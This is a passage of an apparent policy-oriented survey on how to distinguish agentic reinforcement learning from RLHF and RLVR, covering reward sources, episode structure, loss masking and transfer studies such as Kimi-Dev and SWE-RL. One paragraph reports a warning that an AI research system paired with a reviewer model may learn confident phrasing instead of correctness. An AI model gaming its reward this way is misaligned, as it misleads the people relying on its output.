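The agentic RL survey by Zhang and colleagues does the opposite, because it calls all training that ends after one response "preference-based". Its section on reward functions says that such training commonly rewards verifiable correctness, using either a rule-based verifier or a neural reward model, and cites DeepSeek's R1 for the verifier. The next lines say the score comes from a human or AI preference model, which does not fit an answer key. The survey instead lists passing unit tests as an example of an agentic reward. A law that exempted preference training and used the survey's definition would therefore exempt the reinforcement learning behind R1.

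### Capability training and alignment training

The type of reward is some evidence of the developer's purpose, because programs can most easily check tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics and coding, and developers also use these tasks to improve reasoning. But it is too simple to say that verifiable rewards make a model more capable while preference rewards make it aligned, meaning that it behaves as people want. The forum post that accepts RLHF but rejects rewards for solving complex problems comes close to this view.

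But verifiable signals can also train good behaviour. In Yu's experiment, an agent trained on the gate's verdicts learned to take fewer forbidden actions. Tülu 3 trained a model on instructions whose compliance could be checked, which is closer to training obedience than reasoning.

Learned judgements can also train capability. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics, and the models got better at science questions. Much earlier, Christiano and colleagues used only human preferences to teach simulated robots new movements. *DeepSeekMath* applies DPO to pairs chosen by correctness, which uses a preference optimization formula to train mathematics.

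Some rewards serve both purposes. The bicarbonate rubric gives credit for a correct calculation and for explaining why the full dose is risky. An inspector could reasonably classify that explanation as either medical knowledge or safe behaviour. If a rule depends on purpose, the developer would have to state the purpose separately, and an inspector would need other evidence, such as the choice of tasks, to assess it.

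### Whether the reward reveals an agent

Preferences and unit tests can each supply the reward in both chat and agentic episodes, so a regulator can't infer the kind of episode from the source of reward alone.

| | One response | Several turns, with replies from an environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Human preferences** | InstructGPT's replies to users | WebGPT's answers after web searches |
| **A program's check** | A LeetCode exercise | Repairing a bug in a repository |

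Suppose the customer-service company trains a model that can look up orders, ask the customer questions and issue refunds. No program can check whether the model handled a complaint well, so people compare complete records of two conversations, and the company trains a reward model on their choices. The company could truthfully declare this as RLHF, even though the model would be learning to take actions with real consequences over many turns.

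Preference scores are especially useful for agents whose work has no simple check, such as those that write research papers. Ding and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, a research system whose developers paired it with a reviewer model, CycleReviewer. They warn that in such pairings the reviewer's biases become the research system's objective, so the system may learn confident phrasing or a familiar section structure instead of correctness.

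By contrast, a programming exercise that the model answers in a single attempt is RLVR and not agentic RL, by the usual definition. The prompt might ask for a function that finds the longest word in a sentence. The model writes the whole function in one response, a sandbox runs it on the test cases, and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. It never sees an error message or gets a second try.

An inspector could easily confuse this exercise with the bug-repair task, because in both the reward comes from a program that converts the results of unit tests, run in a sandbox, into a score. But in the bug-repair run, the model sees the test results before the attempt ends and can use them to decide what to do next.

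## Turns, tools and environments

The episode structure, the last of the four parts of a recipe, determines whether a model can use results before its attempt ends. It is the best candidate for what separates agentic training from the other kinds, but researchers define that difference in several ways.

### One step or many

Zhang and colleagues describe the contrast using Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of tasks in which each choice affects what can happen next. They treat any training that ends after one response as a single-step MDP, and agentic RL as an MDP with many steps.

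| Symbol | Meaning | Single answer | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | States: the situations that can arise | The prompt | The contents of the repository after each command |
| *O* | Observations: what the model sees of the state | The whole prompt | The files it has opened, the error messages |
| *A* | Actions | A written response | Text, plus commands such as "run the tests" |
| *P* | Transition: the probability of each next state, given the current state and action | The episode ends, with probability 1 | Depends on the command and the environment |
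| *R* | Reward | One score for the response | A score for finishing, perhaps smaller ones for progress |
| *T* | Horizon: the number of steps | 1 | More than 1 |
| γ | Discount factor: how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |

The repair task is "partially observable" because the repository may hold thousands of files and the model sees only the few it has opened. In the single-answer case, the model has nothing to observe beyond the prompt.

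The two kinds of training then have different objectives:

single answer: maximise the average of r(a)

agentic: maximise the average of Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_t), for t from 0 to T − 1

Here r(a) is the score of response *a*, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step *t*. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the only reward is 1 for a successful repair. A repair that succeeds on the fifth step is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and one that succeeds on the fourteenth is worth about 0.51, so training favours quick repairs. If T is 1, the agentic formula has a single term and becomes the single-answer objective, a special case that Zhang and colleagues call "degenerate".

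### What counts as a step

The value of T depends on what counts as an action. In the PPO formulas, every token is an action, so a 300-token answer to the train question is an episode of 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues get T = 1 only because they count the whole response as one action. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses separate counters for turns and tokens.

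A whole interaction can also be counted as one step. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train models to run Python code while they work on mathematics problems. They call this agentic RL, but they write it as one prompt and one output, with the results of the code inside the output. Apart from a symbol for the available tools, their objective is the same as the RLVR objective in *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for training models with tools. A repair attempt with 14 turns and 6,000 tokens could therefore honestly be reported as having a horizon of 14, 6,000 or 1.

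However T is counted, a model answering without tools picks every token added to the record after the prompt. During a repair, text the model did not write, such as an error message, also enters the record, and the model has to continue from there. Whether such text enters between the prompt and the end of the attempt is therefore a more stable question than whether T is greater than 1.

Partial observability is no easier to use as a test. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software agents, defines the state as the prompt plus every tool call and its output so far. The model can see all of that, so the process is fully observable under this definition. Zhang and colleagues define the state as that of the whole world, most of which the model can't see. Both definitions fit the same training program, so two developers could give opposite answers on a form and both be right.

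Even the number of turns can be misleading, because one action can be a sequence of smaller ones, as Zhang and colleagues allow. A model that writes a script to open 40 files, change a line in each and run the tests has used one turn, while another model might use 80 turns to do the same work one step at a time.

### Looser and stricter definitions

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, define agentic RL more loosely, as placing a model in a continuous feedback loop and optimising the total reward of whole trajectories instead of single responses. They present tool use as something the training teaches but don't require it. *SENTINEL* (2026) is narrower in one respect, since it defines agentic RL as multi-step interaction with "executable" environments, which suggests software that runs the model's commands.

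Jiang and colleagues require both several turns and tools. They contrast this with RLVR, which they treat as limited to a single turn, and name three further features:

- training assigns credit across tool calls, not only to the final answer;
- the program handles returned text separately from the model's own text;
- the tool software copes with slow or failing tools.

The definitions give different results for two simple cases. In one, the company's model talks to a simulated customer and has no tools. In the other, a model solving a math problem may run one piece of Python before it answers.

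| Definition | Simulated customer, no tools | One piece of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: many steps in a changing, partly visible environment | Agentic | Agentic |
| Cui and colleagues: feedback loop, reward for whole trajectories | Agentic | Agentic |
| Yu, Yang and colleagues: tool feedback during reasoning | Not agentic | Agentic |
| Jiang and colleagues: several turns and tools | Not agentic | Unclear |

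Jiang and colleagues present their mathematics model as an example of agentic training, but its training settings allow at most one turn. That appears to mean the model calls the interpreter once, reads the result and writes its answer. The attempt has one turn if a developer counts calls and two if the developer counts stretches of model text. The same paper describes ToRL and the search-trained model Search-R1 as agentic, but also discusses them in an appendix section headed RLVR.

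"Agentic" doesn't always refer to training. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "agentic reasoning" for abilities such as planning, tool use and search, whether developers produce them by changing a model's weights or only by how they prompt and connect a finished model. So a company could call its product agentic even if it trained the model only on single answers.

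### One training episode

Jiang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO to use a search tool. In the following episode, which they print, the model is asked for the birth name of Nadeem Siddique's favourite boxer.

1. The model writes a short plan, to find the boxer and then his birth name. It follows this with a search query and a marker that closes the query.
2. The training program looks out for that marker. When the marker appears, the program pauses the model, cuts out the query and sends it to the search tool. The plan stays in the record, but the tool never receives it.
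3. The tool returns three passages about Siddique, one of which mentions that he likes Sugar Ray Robinson. The program pastes the passages into the record, and the model continues from there.
4. The model searches for Robinson's birth name, and one of the new passages gives it as Walker Smith Jr.
5. The model writes the name as its final answer and makes no further request, which ends the episode. The program would also have ended the episode if the model had reached the turn limit.
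6. The program compares the answer with the key and gives a reward of 1.

The program should train only on tokens the model wrote, so the passages, like the sandbox's replies in bug repair, should contribute nothing to the gradient. A simple program would include them by mistake, because it can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, including text the model didn't write. Developers therefore mask the returned text, which means that the model receives it as input but the program leaves it out of the loss.

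Suppose the model wrote 150 tokens and the search tool returned 600. Without a mask, 80% of the tokens in the update would be encyclopaedia text, and a successful attempt would train the model to reproduce search results. Jiang and colleagues note that this can make training unstable. A mask limits GRPO's average to the 150 tokens the model wrote.

Credit assignment means working out which of the model's choices earned the reward. Plain GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In a hypothetical set of four attempts at the boxer question, the first three begin with a good search. Two of those end with the right answer, but the third misreads the second set of passages and fails. The fourth begins with a useless search and also fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The third attempt's good search therefore gets −1, the same as the fourth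 attempt's useless search.

A method that assigns credit by turn would separate these. Half of the attempts succeeded, compared with two thirds of those that began with a good search. The good search raised the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.67, an advantage of +0.17. The misreading lowered it from 0.67 to 0, an advantage of −0.67. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar method, which estimates credit at the boundaries between tool calls. Four attempts are far too few for reliable estimates. Zhang and colleagues regard credit assignment over long episodes as largely unsolved.

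Single-answer training has the same problem, since GRPO gives equal credit to the good and bad steps of a written proof. Tool calls make it worse by lengthening episodes, but they also mark natural places to divide the record.

### The extra software

A program that trains on single answers needs a way to generate text, a way to score it and an update rule. Jiang and colleagues had to add a good deal for tools:

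- a list of markers that show when the model is calling each tool;
- a server that runs the tools, separate from the program that changes the weights;
- a stored state for each attempt, such as the files it has edited, which the server updates after every call and deletes at the end;
- limits on the number of turns and on the length of returned text;
- a rule for attempts that crash or take too long, which in one of their setups earn a reward of 0 and add nothing to the update.

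If the program handles a batch of attempts together, every attempt waits until the slowest has finished writing its tool request, and expensive chips sit idle. When Jiang and colleagues let each attempt call its tool as soon as it was ready, the time to generate a batch on eight H100 chips fell from 87 to 66 seconds for mathematics with Python and from 193 to 98 seconds for web search.

Joining a model's output and a tool's reply as text before converting them to tokens can slightly change the training record. In one case, the last character of the model's code is token 29 and the line break at the start of the tool's reply is token 198. A program that joins the two texts first may store the single token 397 instead, and would then train the model on a token it never wrote.

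A mask for returned text and a stored state for each attempt are good evidence of agentic RL, because they would have no purpose if the model never read a reply from a tool or environment. A sandbox alone is weak evidence, because ordinary RLVR on programming exercises also needs one.

But the software shows only what a model is allowed to do. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a training run on image-and-text reasoning in which the model could call a tool or answer directly. About 27% of attempts contained a tool call at the start of training, and the share stayed between 20% and 35%. Most episodes were therefore single answers with no tool call.

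The share can also change a lot during a run. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained to write database queries soon stopped testing most of them because it could predict the results, while a web-search model made many more calls as training went on. Their visual reasoning model stopped using tools entirely unless the reward encouraged it. Yu and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 for each tool call, up to a limit. Such a bonus is fairly clear evidence that the developer wants the model to use tools.

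### Hard cases

**Long reasoning without tools.** A model may write 8,000 tokens on an olympiad problem, notice a mistake halfway through and start again. This involves planning and self-correction, which Zhang and colleagues include among the abilities that agentic RL develops. But the model checks its work with the same weights that made the mistake, and it gets no outside feedback while it works. Under any definition that requires feedback before the end, this is not agentic training, however long the reasoning is.

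**Reasoning with a Python interpreter.** ToRL and ReTool, a similar method, return outside text to the model. Unlike most outside text, it is the output of the model's own code, which the model could in principle have worked out by hand. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the ToRL model with 7 billion parameters averaged 61.1% across six mathematics benchmarks, and a similar model trained without tools averaged 58.2%. On these tests, the interpreter mostly helped with hard problems. ToRL scored 43.3% against 30.0% on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition, but 92.7% against 94.6% on the school problems in GSM8K.

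Such a recipe often has an earlier stage that the term "agentic RL" doesn't cover. ReTool's developers first fine-tuned their model on written solutions in which code and its results replaced some of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on this dataset and, separately, on records of models actually using tools. The model averaged 3.65% on the 2025 AIME after training on ReTool's dataset and 29.79% after training on the records. It therefore learned much of its tool use before any reinforcement learning began, from data that already contained turns and replies.

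**Search during reasoning.** Search-R1 is a stronger case, because the retrieved passages contain facts that the model may not know and could not calculate. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) classes it as agentic RL. However, a search doesn't change the document collection, so repeating a query would return the same passages.

Jiang and colleagues trained their own version with GRPO, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and at most two turns. They tested it on seven sets of questions.

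| Model | Average accuracy | Questions with one fact (Natural Questions) | Questions that link several facts (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no search | 18.1% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| Search-R1, trained with GRPO | 35.0% | 39.5% | 12.5% |
| Search-R1, trained with PPO | 43.1% | 48.0% | 19.6% |
| Version by Jiang and colleagues, trained with GRPO | 45.9% | 49.3% | 19.3% |

The first row is a poor baseline because that model had no search tool, and giving any model the tool would produce some of the gain without training. The two GRPO rows also differ by almost 11 points, so recipe details matter about as much as the choice between GRPO and PPO.

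*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the effects better by comparing reinforcement learning with imitation of expert search records on the same training data. Both methods helped by similar amounts when a question needed two unrelated lookups. When the second search depended on the result of the first, reinforcement learning had a net gain of 4 and imitation a net loss of 4. The numbers are small, and the experiment used one model and a collection of only ten paragraphs, but the results suggest that practice matters most when a later action depends on an earlier reply.

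The longest-word exercise has one turn, and only the grader runs the code. A developer can make it a multi-turn task by returning the failed tests to the model and allowing another try. Once the extra software for this is in place, the developer can make the switch by changing one number in a settings file.

Feedback can also reach the model between attempts instead of within them. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Apple to write code, operate phones, call tools and tidy simulated houses. After a failed attempt, their program sometimes puts the failed strategy and any error messages into the prompt for a new attempt at the same task, to get a better strategy. Their episodes already had several steps, but a developer could use the same method on single answers. Every episode would then have one turn,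 even though the model was learning to respond to test failures.

**Chat with a simulated user.** Suppose the company has a second model play a customer who wants a refund, and the trained model must settle the complaint over ten messages. Zhang and colleagues count user messages among the signals an agent gathers, but they also describe ordinary text as output that doesn't change the environment. That description doesn't fit this case, where the trained model's text acts on its environment because a rude reply would make the simulated customer angrier.

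Ordinary chat training can look multi-turn on paper. If a company takes nine messages from a stored conversation and trains the model only on its reply to the last one, the record shows ten messages. But the episode has one turn, because the nine earlier messages are all part of the prompt and nobody answers the new reply.

**A model as the environment.** A language model can be the agent, the environment or both, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of earlier visits to imitate environments such as a shopping website. An agent chooses an action, the model generates the contents of the next page, and the two alternate without contacting the real site. The researchers use this to estimate how well a new agent would perform, not to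 train agents.

If a developer did train an agent this way, each episode would have the same structure as one on the real website. The agent would act, read a reply it did not write and adjust. A definition that requires an "executable" environment might exclude this training, because no shop software runs. If the agent itself wrote what it expected the next page to show, the run would again be long reasoning without tools. The loss mask is a practical way to tell these cases apart, because a correct program would exclude the imitator's text from the loss but include the agent's own predictions.

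### Four properties in one word

These cases are hard to classify because "agentic" combines four properties that can occur separately:

- *Outside text enters the episode.* The model reads something it did not write and can respond to it before the attempt ends.
- *State persists.* Something other than the written record carries over, so that an early action changes what a later one finds.
- *Actions have effects.* The model does more than ask for information. It edits, sends, buys or deletes something.
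- *Episodes are long.* The model has to keep working towards a goal over many turns.

| Training case | Outside text | Persistent state | Effects | Long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | No | No | No | Many tokens, one turn |
| Reasoning with Python | Yes | Only if the interpreter remembers earlier code | Usually confined to the sandbox | Usually a few turns |
| Search during reasoning | Yes | No | No | Often 2 to 5 turns |
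| Code run only by the grader | No | No | No, in most exercises | One turn |
| Chat with a simulated user | Yes | Yes, if the user keeps information or a mood that its messages don't show | On the simulated user | Varies |
| Imitated website | Yes | Imitated | Imitated | Varies |
| Bug repair | Yes | Yes | On a copy of the repository | Up to 100 turns |

State and effects are easy to confuse. A Python session that remembers a variable has persistent state but no effect outside the session. An agent whose only action is to send an email has an outside effect, but no state persists within the episode because sending the email ends it.

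*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats the move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention as the most important conceptual change in agentic AI. It adds that good reasoning doesn't determine whether an agent has permission to use a tool or whether the side effects are right. The reward program can help an inspector see which kind of task the model is practising. In the search episode, the program checks the model's answer. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, it checks the state of the environment after the task, regardless of how the model went about it. A reward that depends on what has changed outside the model is strong evidence that the model is learning to act.

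The number of turns has a large effect on what training teaches. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after multi-turn GRPO on coding, calling software functions, querying databases and crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The trained models were clearly better when they had plenty of turns, but with few turns their advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

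To find out why, they took positions from the middle of attempts and had the model with 4 billion weights propose 16 next actions from each, before and after training. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of positions in the coding task and 42.8% in the ice task. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before each position, the trained model did better in 67.3% of coding positions and 65.7% of ice positions. When the models continued from these errors, the trained one solved 38.5% of the coding tasks and the original solved 22.9%. Multi-turn training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, while its individual steps were no better than before.

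The comparison was with the untrained model, not one that had practised the same tasks in a single turn, so we can't tell from it how much of the recovery skill came from the turns themselves. Researchers also disagree about how far this training goes beyond what a model could already do. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained models solved more tasks than the originals even when both had several attempts. In the coding task used by Szot and colleagues, the original model solved 69% of problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, while the best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached a success rate of only 64% and their own method reached 73%. Both results can hold, because the original model is much harder to beat when it has 2,048 attempts.

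The turn limit can also vary within a run. Zhu and colleagues propose varying it during training so that a model also learns to work with few turns, and they report better results across different limits. A declaration of such a run would have to give the range of limits.

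## Whether one kind of training teaches the abilities of another

A rule that singles out agentic RL is based on the assumption that training over several turns teaches models something that other training doesn't. Suppose a company trained a model only to fix bugs in a single answer, and the model handled a 50-turn repair as well as one that had practised such episodes. An inspector who read "one turn" on the declaration would learn little about what the finished model can do. Most tests of how far abilities carry over use software tasks, because the same bug can be set as a single question or as a long episode.

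### Fixing bugs one step at a time

The two main experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects on GitHub. The model writes a change to the code, and the bug counts as solved if the changed code passes the unit tests. An agent decides which files to open and when to run something. In the Agentless method, a fixed program makes those decisions. It shows the model a list of files and asks which need changing, then shows it those files and asks for the edit. The model gives one answer to each request, so developers can train it on these requests with RLVR.

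In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), mainly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tested whether this training also prepares a model to be an agent. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which has 72 billion weights, in three stages.

1. Mid-training continues next-token prediction after ordinary pre-training, but on selected data. The model read about 150 billion tokens, built mostly from code changes on GitHub.
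2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 had written while finding bugs, fixing them and writing tests.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model practised only the editing step. It answered each problem ten times, and an answer earned 1 or 0 depending on the result of running the tests. The update rule was much like GRPO.

With the fixed program, the model solved 48.0% of the bugs when it wrote one fix and one test for each. It solved 60.4% when it wrote 40 fixes and 40 tests per bug and submitted the fix that did best.

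Yang and colleagues then turned the model into an agent by fine-tuning it on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, repairing bugs over many turns. They did no multi-turn reinforcement learning. The agent solved 48.6% of the bugs, with one attempt of up to 100 turns at each.

To see how much the earlier training had helped, they gave the same fine-tuning to four versions of the model: the original and the version after each stage. The fully trained version needed only 100 of the records to match the original's best result with all 5,016. In long episodes, the original stopped improving much after about 50 turns, while the fully trained version was still solving more bugs beyond 70.

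Over three runs, the agent built from the original model had fixed 484 bugs by the end of its first edit, before it tested the result, and the agent built from the fully trained model had fixed 605. Later turns added 94 fixes for the first agent and 113 for the second. Of the second agent's 140 extra fixes, 121 therefore came from better first edits and 19 from later turns. The split is approximate because another language model marked where each phase of the work began.

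*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) did not even run the code. The team, at Meta, collected pull requests (proposed code changes) that the projects had accepted. Llama 3.3 70B was given a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and it reasoned and wrote an edit in one answer. An answer scored −1 if its format was wrong, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matched the programmers' change. GRPO ran for 1,600 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step, or about 819,000 answers in total.

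Wei and colleagues' model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a simplified version of the Agentless program, which generated 500 fixes per bug. They added no agentic data after the reinforcement learning. The result shows transfer to parts of the job that the reinforcement learning had left out, because the model also had to choose the files and write the tests. It doesn't show how the model would manage its own turns, because the fixed program controlled the order of the work.

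The training also improved some other abilities. On questions about what a piece of code does, the score for working out a program's input rose from 60.5% to 71.6%. The score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but most of that gain came from following the required answer format, since the original model already scored 70.9% when the graders accepted a second format. Performance on hard tasks with software libraries didn't change.

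### Three explanations for the same result

If training on single answers produces a better agent, there are at least three possible reasons:

- *Shared skills.* Recognising the faulty line and writing the correction are the same work whether a program or the model decides when to do them.
- *Earlier agent data.* The model may have read many records of agents at work during pre-training or mid-training, so that later training only brings this behaviour out.
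- *Scaffolding.* The software around the finished model may do the planning, for example by dividing up the job or choosing among many answers.

*Kimi-Dev* is weaker evidence for shared skills than it first appears, because its mid-training data included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work, in which a model searches a repository, opens files, reads the replies and makes edits without running any code. The training repeated this material four times, so it made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. The model also learned to predict the tools' replies, which a correct agentic RL program would mask. A declaration that listed only the reinforcement learning stage would therefore omit the multi-turn training.

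Much of the benefit was already present after mid-training. The mid-trained version lagged behind the two later ones when it had almost no agent records to learn from, but it roughly caught up with 200. The later stages used only single answers, yet they still improved the first edits and the use of long episodes. However, without any agent fine-tuning, the version trained with reinforcement learning did worse as an agent than the one before it. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the Agentless format.

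*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (October 2026) separates the effects of software knowledge and agent data more directly. It gave Nemotron models different mid-training and then identical supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary software-engineering data alone gave much smaller gains than a mixture that included records of agents at work. The full mixture raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, the hardest benchmark in the study, from 11.7 to 15.7. According to the paper, each comparison was a single run, and differences of one or two points could be noise. The fine-tuning also concentrated on agentic tasks, so the results don't show what would happen after ordinary chat or reasoning training.

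*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small model. After matching post-training, versions that had agentic mid-training did better on agent benchmarks than versions that had not. A significant part of the improvement came in the first 34 billion of 340 billion tokens. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that agentic mid-training data should preserve the whole exchange between agent and environment, including replies from a real development environment. Earlier agent data is therefore a serious alternative to shared skills as an explanation for agentic ability, but none of the three studies tested whether reinforcement learning on single answers could have replaced that data.

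Changing the scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score without any further training. In published results listed by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the agent scaffold SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, another agent scaffold. Different groups produced these figures, so the number of attempts may also differ. The Meta model's own score rose from 33.6% to 41.0% when its scaffold used 500 candidate fixes per bug instead of 20.

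But scaffolding can't explain differences between models that use the same scaffold. When Wei and colleagues supplied the correct files and allowed one edit, the original Llama model fixed 5.4% of the bugs, a version trained by supervised fine-tuning fixed 29.6%, and the GRPO version fixed 34.8%. The original model scored low partly because it used the required format only 12.2% of the time. Both trained versions used it about 96% of the time, so format doesn't explain the gap between them.

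The table shows what each comparison can settle.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | Explanation it can exclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi-Dev*: original and mid-trained models | Scaffold, agent records for fine-tuning | Scaffolding | Whether code changes or simulated agent work helped |
| *Kimi-Dev*: mid-trained and fully trained models | Scaffold, agent records, mid-training | Scaffolding, a difference in agent data | Whether single-answer training would help as much without the simulated agent work |
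| *SWE-RL*: supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | Scaffold, original model, source of bug reports | Scaffolding | Whether the skill helps over several turns |
| *Priming Base Models*: with and without agent records | Supervised fine-tuning | Software knowledge as the whole cause | Whether single-answer reinforcement learning could replace the records |
| GPT-4o in two scaffolds | Weights | Training | Which part of the scaffold helped |

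The missing experiment is a repeat of the *Kimi-Dev* recipe without the simulated agent work. If the fully trained model still adapted from 100 records, shared skills would be the better explanation.

### From many turns back to one

Training on single answers seems to transfer to repeated tries better than the reverse. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on the school math problems in GSM8K. One version answered each problem once. Others had up to eight tries, and after each wrong answer they were told it was wrong and asked to reflect and try again. The version trained on single answers did about as well as the others when all of them had eight tries. The versions trained with repeated tries did worse when they had to answer without feedback.

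The size of the loss depended on the reward. Two of the three schemes gave a correct answer the same reward on the eighth try as on the first, so they did little to encourage getting it right immediately. The third gave a reward of 1 for success on the first try, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. With that scheme, the model lost less of its ability to answer in one go.

This experiment is closer to retrying an exercise than to agentic work, because the prompt already contains everything the model needs and the only feedback is that the answer was wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with complete information. They also tested at a temperature of 0, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so the "independent" answers they compared with eight turns were probably almost identical.

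They also use "multi-turn" differently, counting tool calls as steps within a turn. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), inconsistent use of the term makes results hard to compare, and multi-turn training is more than an extension of single-turn methods.

Zhu and colleagues, whose trained models had mainly learned to recover from mistakes, ran a test in real environments. The table shows the share of their coding tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts, with either the full ten turns or a quarter of that number.

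| Model | A quarter of the turns | All ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, before training | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| After multi-turn GRPO | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| After multi-turn GRPO with varied turn limits | 38.1% | 61.2% |
| 8 billion weights, before training | 42.8% | 56.8% |
| After multi-turn GRPO | 31.5% | 66.5% |
| After multi-turn GRPO with varied turn limits | 45.5% | 66.8% |

Ordinary multi-turn training made both models better at long attempts and worse at short ones. During training of the 4-billion-parameter model, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Varying the turn limit largely prevented this decline, so the cause was probably the generous fixed limit rather than multi-turn training itself. When the limit is low, a model can't rely on fixing a careless first attempt later.

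Comparing these results with those of *Kimi-Dev* suggests that the two kinds of training partly teach different things. Single-answer training mostly improved the first edit, while multi-turn training mostly improved recovery from mistakes. The comparison is only suggestive because the models, tasks and update rules also differed.

### Reasoning, planning and longer tasks

A stronger objection to transfer is that planning over many steps is a separate ability from reasoning about the next one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this with questions that a model answers by following links in a network of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a part of the network that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. They then compared three ways of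 choosing links:

- take the link that looks best now;
- keep several promising paths at once, ranked by how good their links look (beam search);
- simulate where each link leads before choosing (lookahead).

The first two methods became much less accurate as the questions required more links, while lookahead declined more slowly. The choice of the first link mattered most. All three methods did equally well when the researchers forced the correct first link, and all three failed when they forced a tempting wrong one.

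They also proved that always following the highest-scoring link can be arbitrarily bad. If one link scores 0.6 and another 0.4, the method takes the first, even in a network where the first leads to a reward of 0 and the second to an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search has the same problem if enough high-scoring dead ends push out the good link. A model that looks one step further can avoid this problem in some networks where the other methods must fail.

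Wang, Wu and colleagues define reasoning as scoring steps only by their immediate appeal, and their proof applies to models that reason this way. That definition may not fit models trained by reasoning RL, which might consider the consequences of each option while writing thousands of tokens before acting. The experiment also compared ways of using one model without changing its training. Its practical result is about scaffolding, since the 8-billion-weight model with lookahead often beat GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

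Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem, because the trained model still can't revise its early commitments during use. Zhu and colleagues observed recovery from errors, which counts against a strong version of this claim. They also found that the trained model's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the original model as the original model's own, while complete successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model. Multi-turn training may therefore teach a model to combine familiar actions reliably over a long episode.

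In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied where already trained agents fail. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 variants at tasks involving web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so a simple task still counted as short if an agent took 50 actions to finish it.

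As tasks grew longer, success rates fell gradually at first and then dropped sharply. Web agents failed after only small extensions, while operating-system and database agents held up for longer. Some drop would occur even if longer tasks needed no new ability. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct errors would finish 66% of 8-step tasks but only 21% of 30-step tasks. The change in the kinds of failure is better evidence for a separate ability. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning mistakes and forgotten instructions became dominant in longer tasks. In one example, a shopping agent filtered for new products but, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the cart.

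A language model sorted the failures into categories. The researchers compared its labels with a person's on 40 attempts, and agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the categories leave room for judgement.

Neither of these studies compared models trained on single answers with models trained on long episodes. They show that good individual steps don't guarantee success on a long task, but not which training would teach the missing ability. *Kimi-Dev* is more informative here. Single-answer training helped its agents even at 70 turns, but only after they had also learned from records of an agent at work.

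## Published recipes that fit several labels

Developers of released models usually combine the kinds of training that transfer researchers deliberately keep separate, and they name the stages for their own convenience. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, the recipes of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 follow the same basic sequence under different names. Both begin with imitation, continue with reinforcement learning, and then repeat the two stages.

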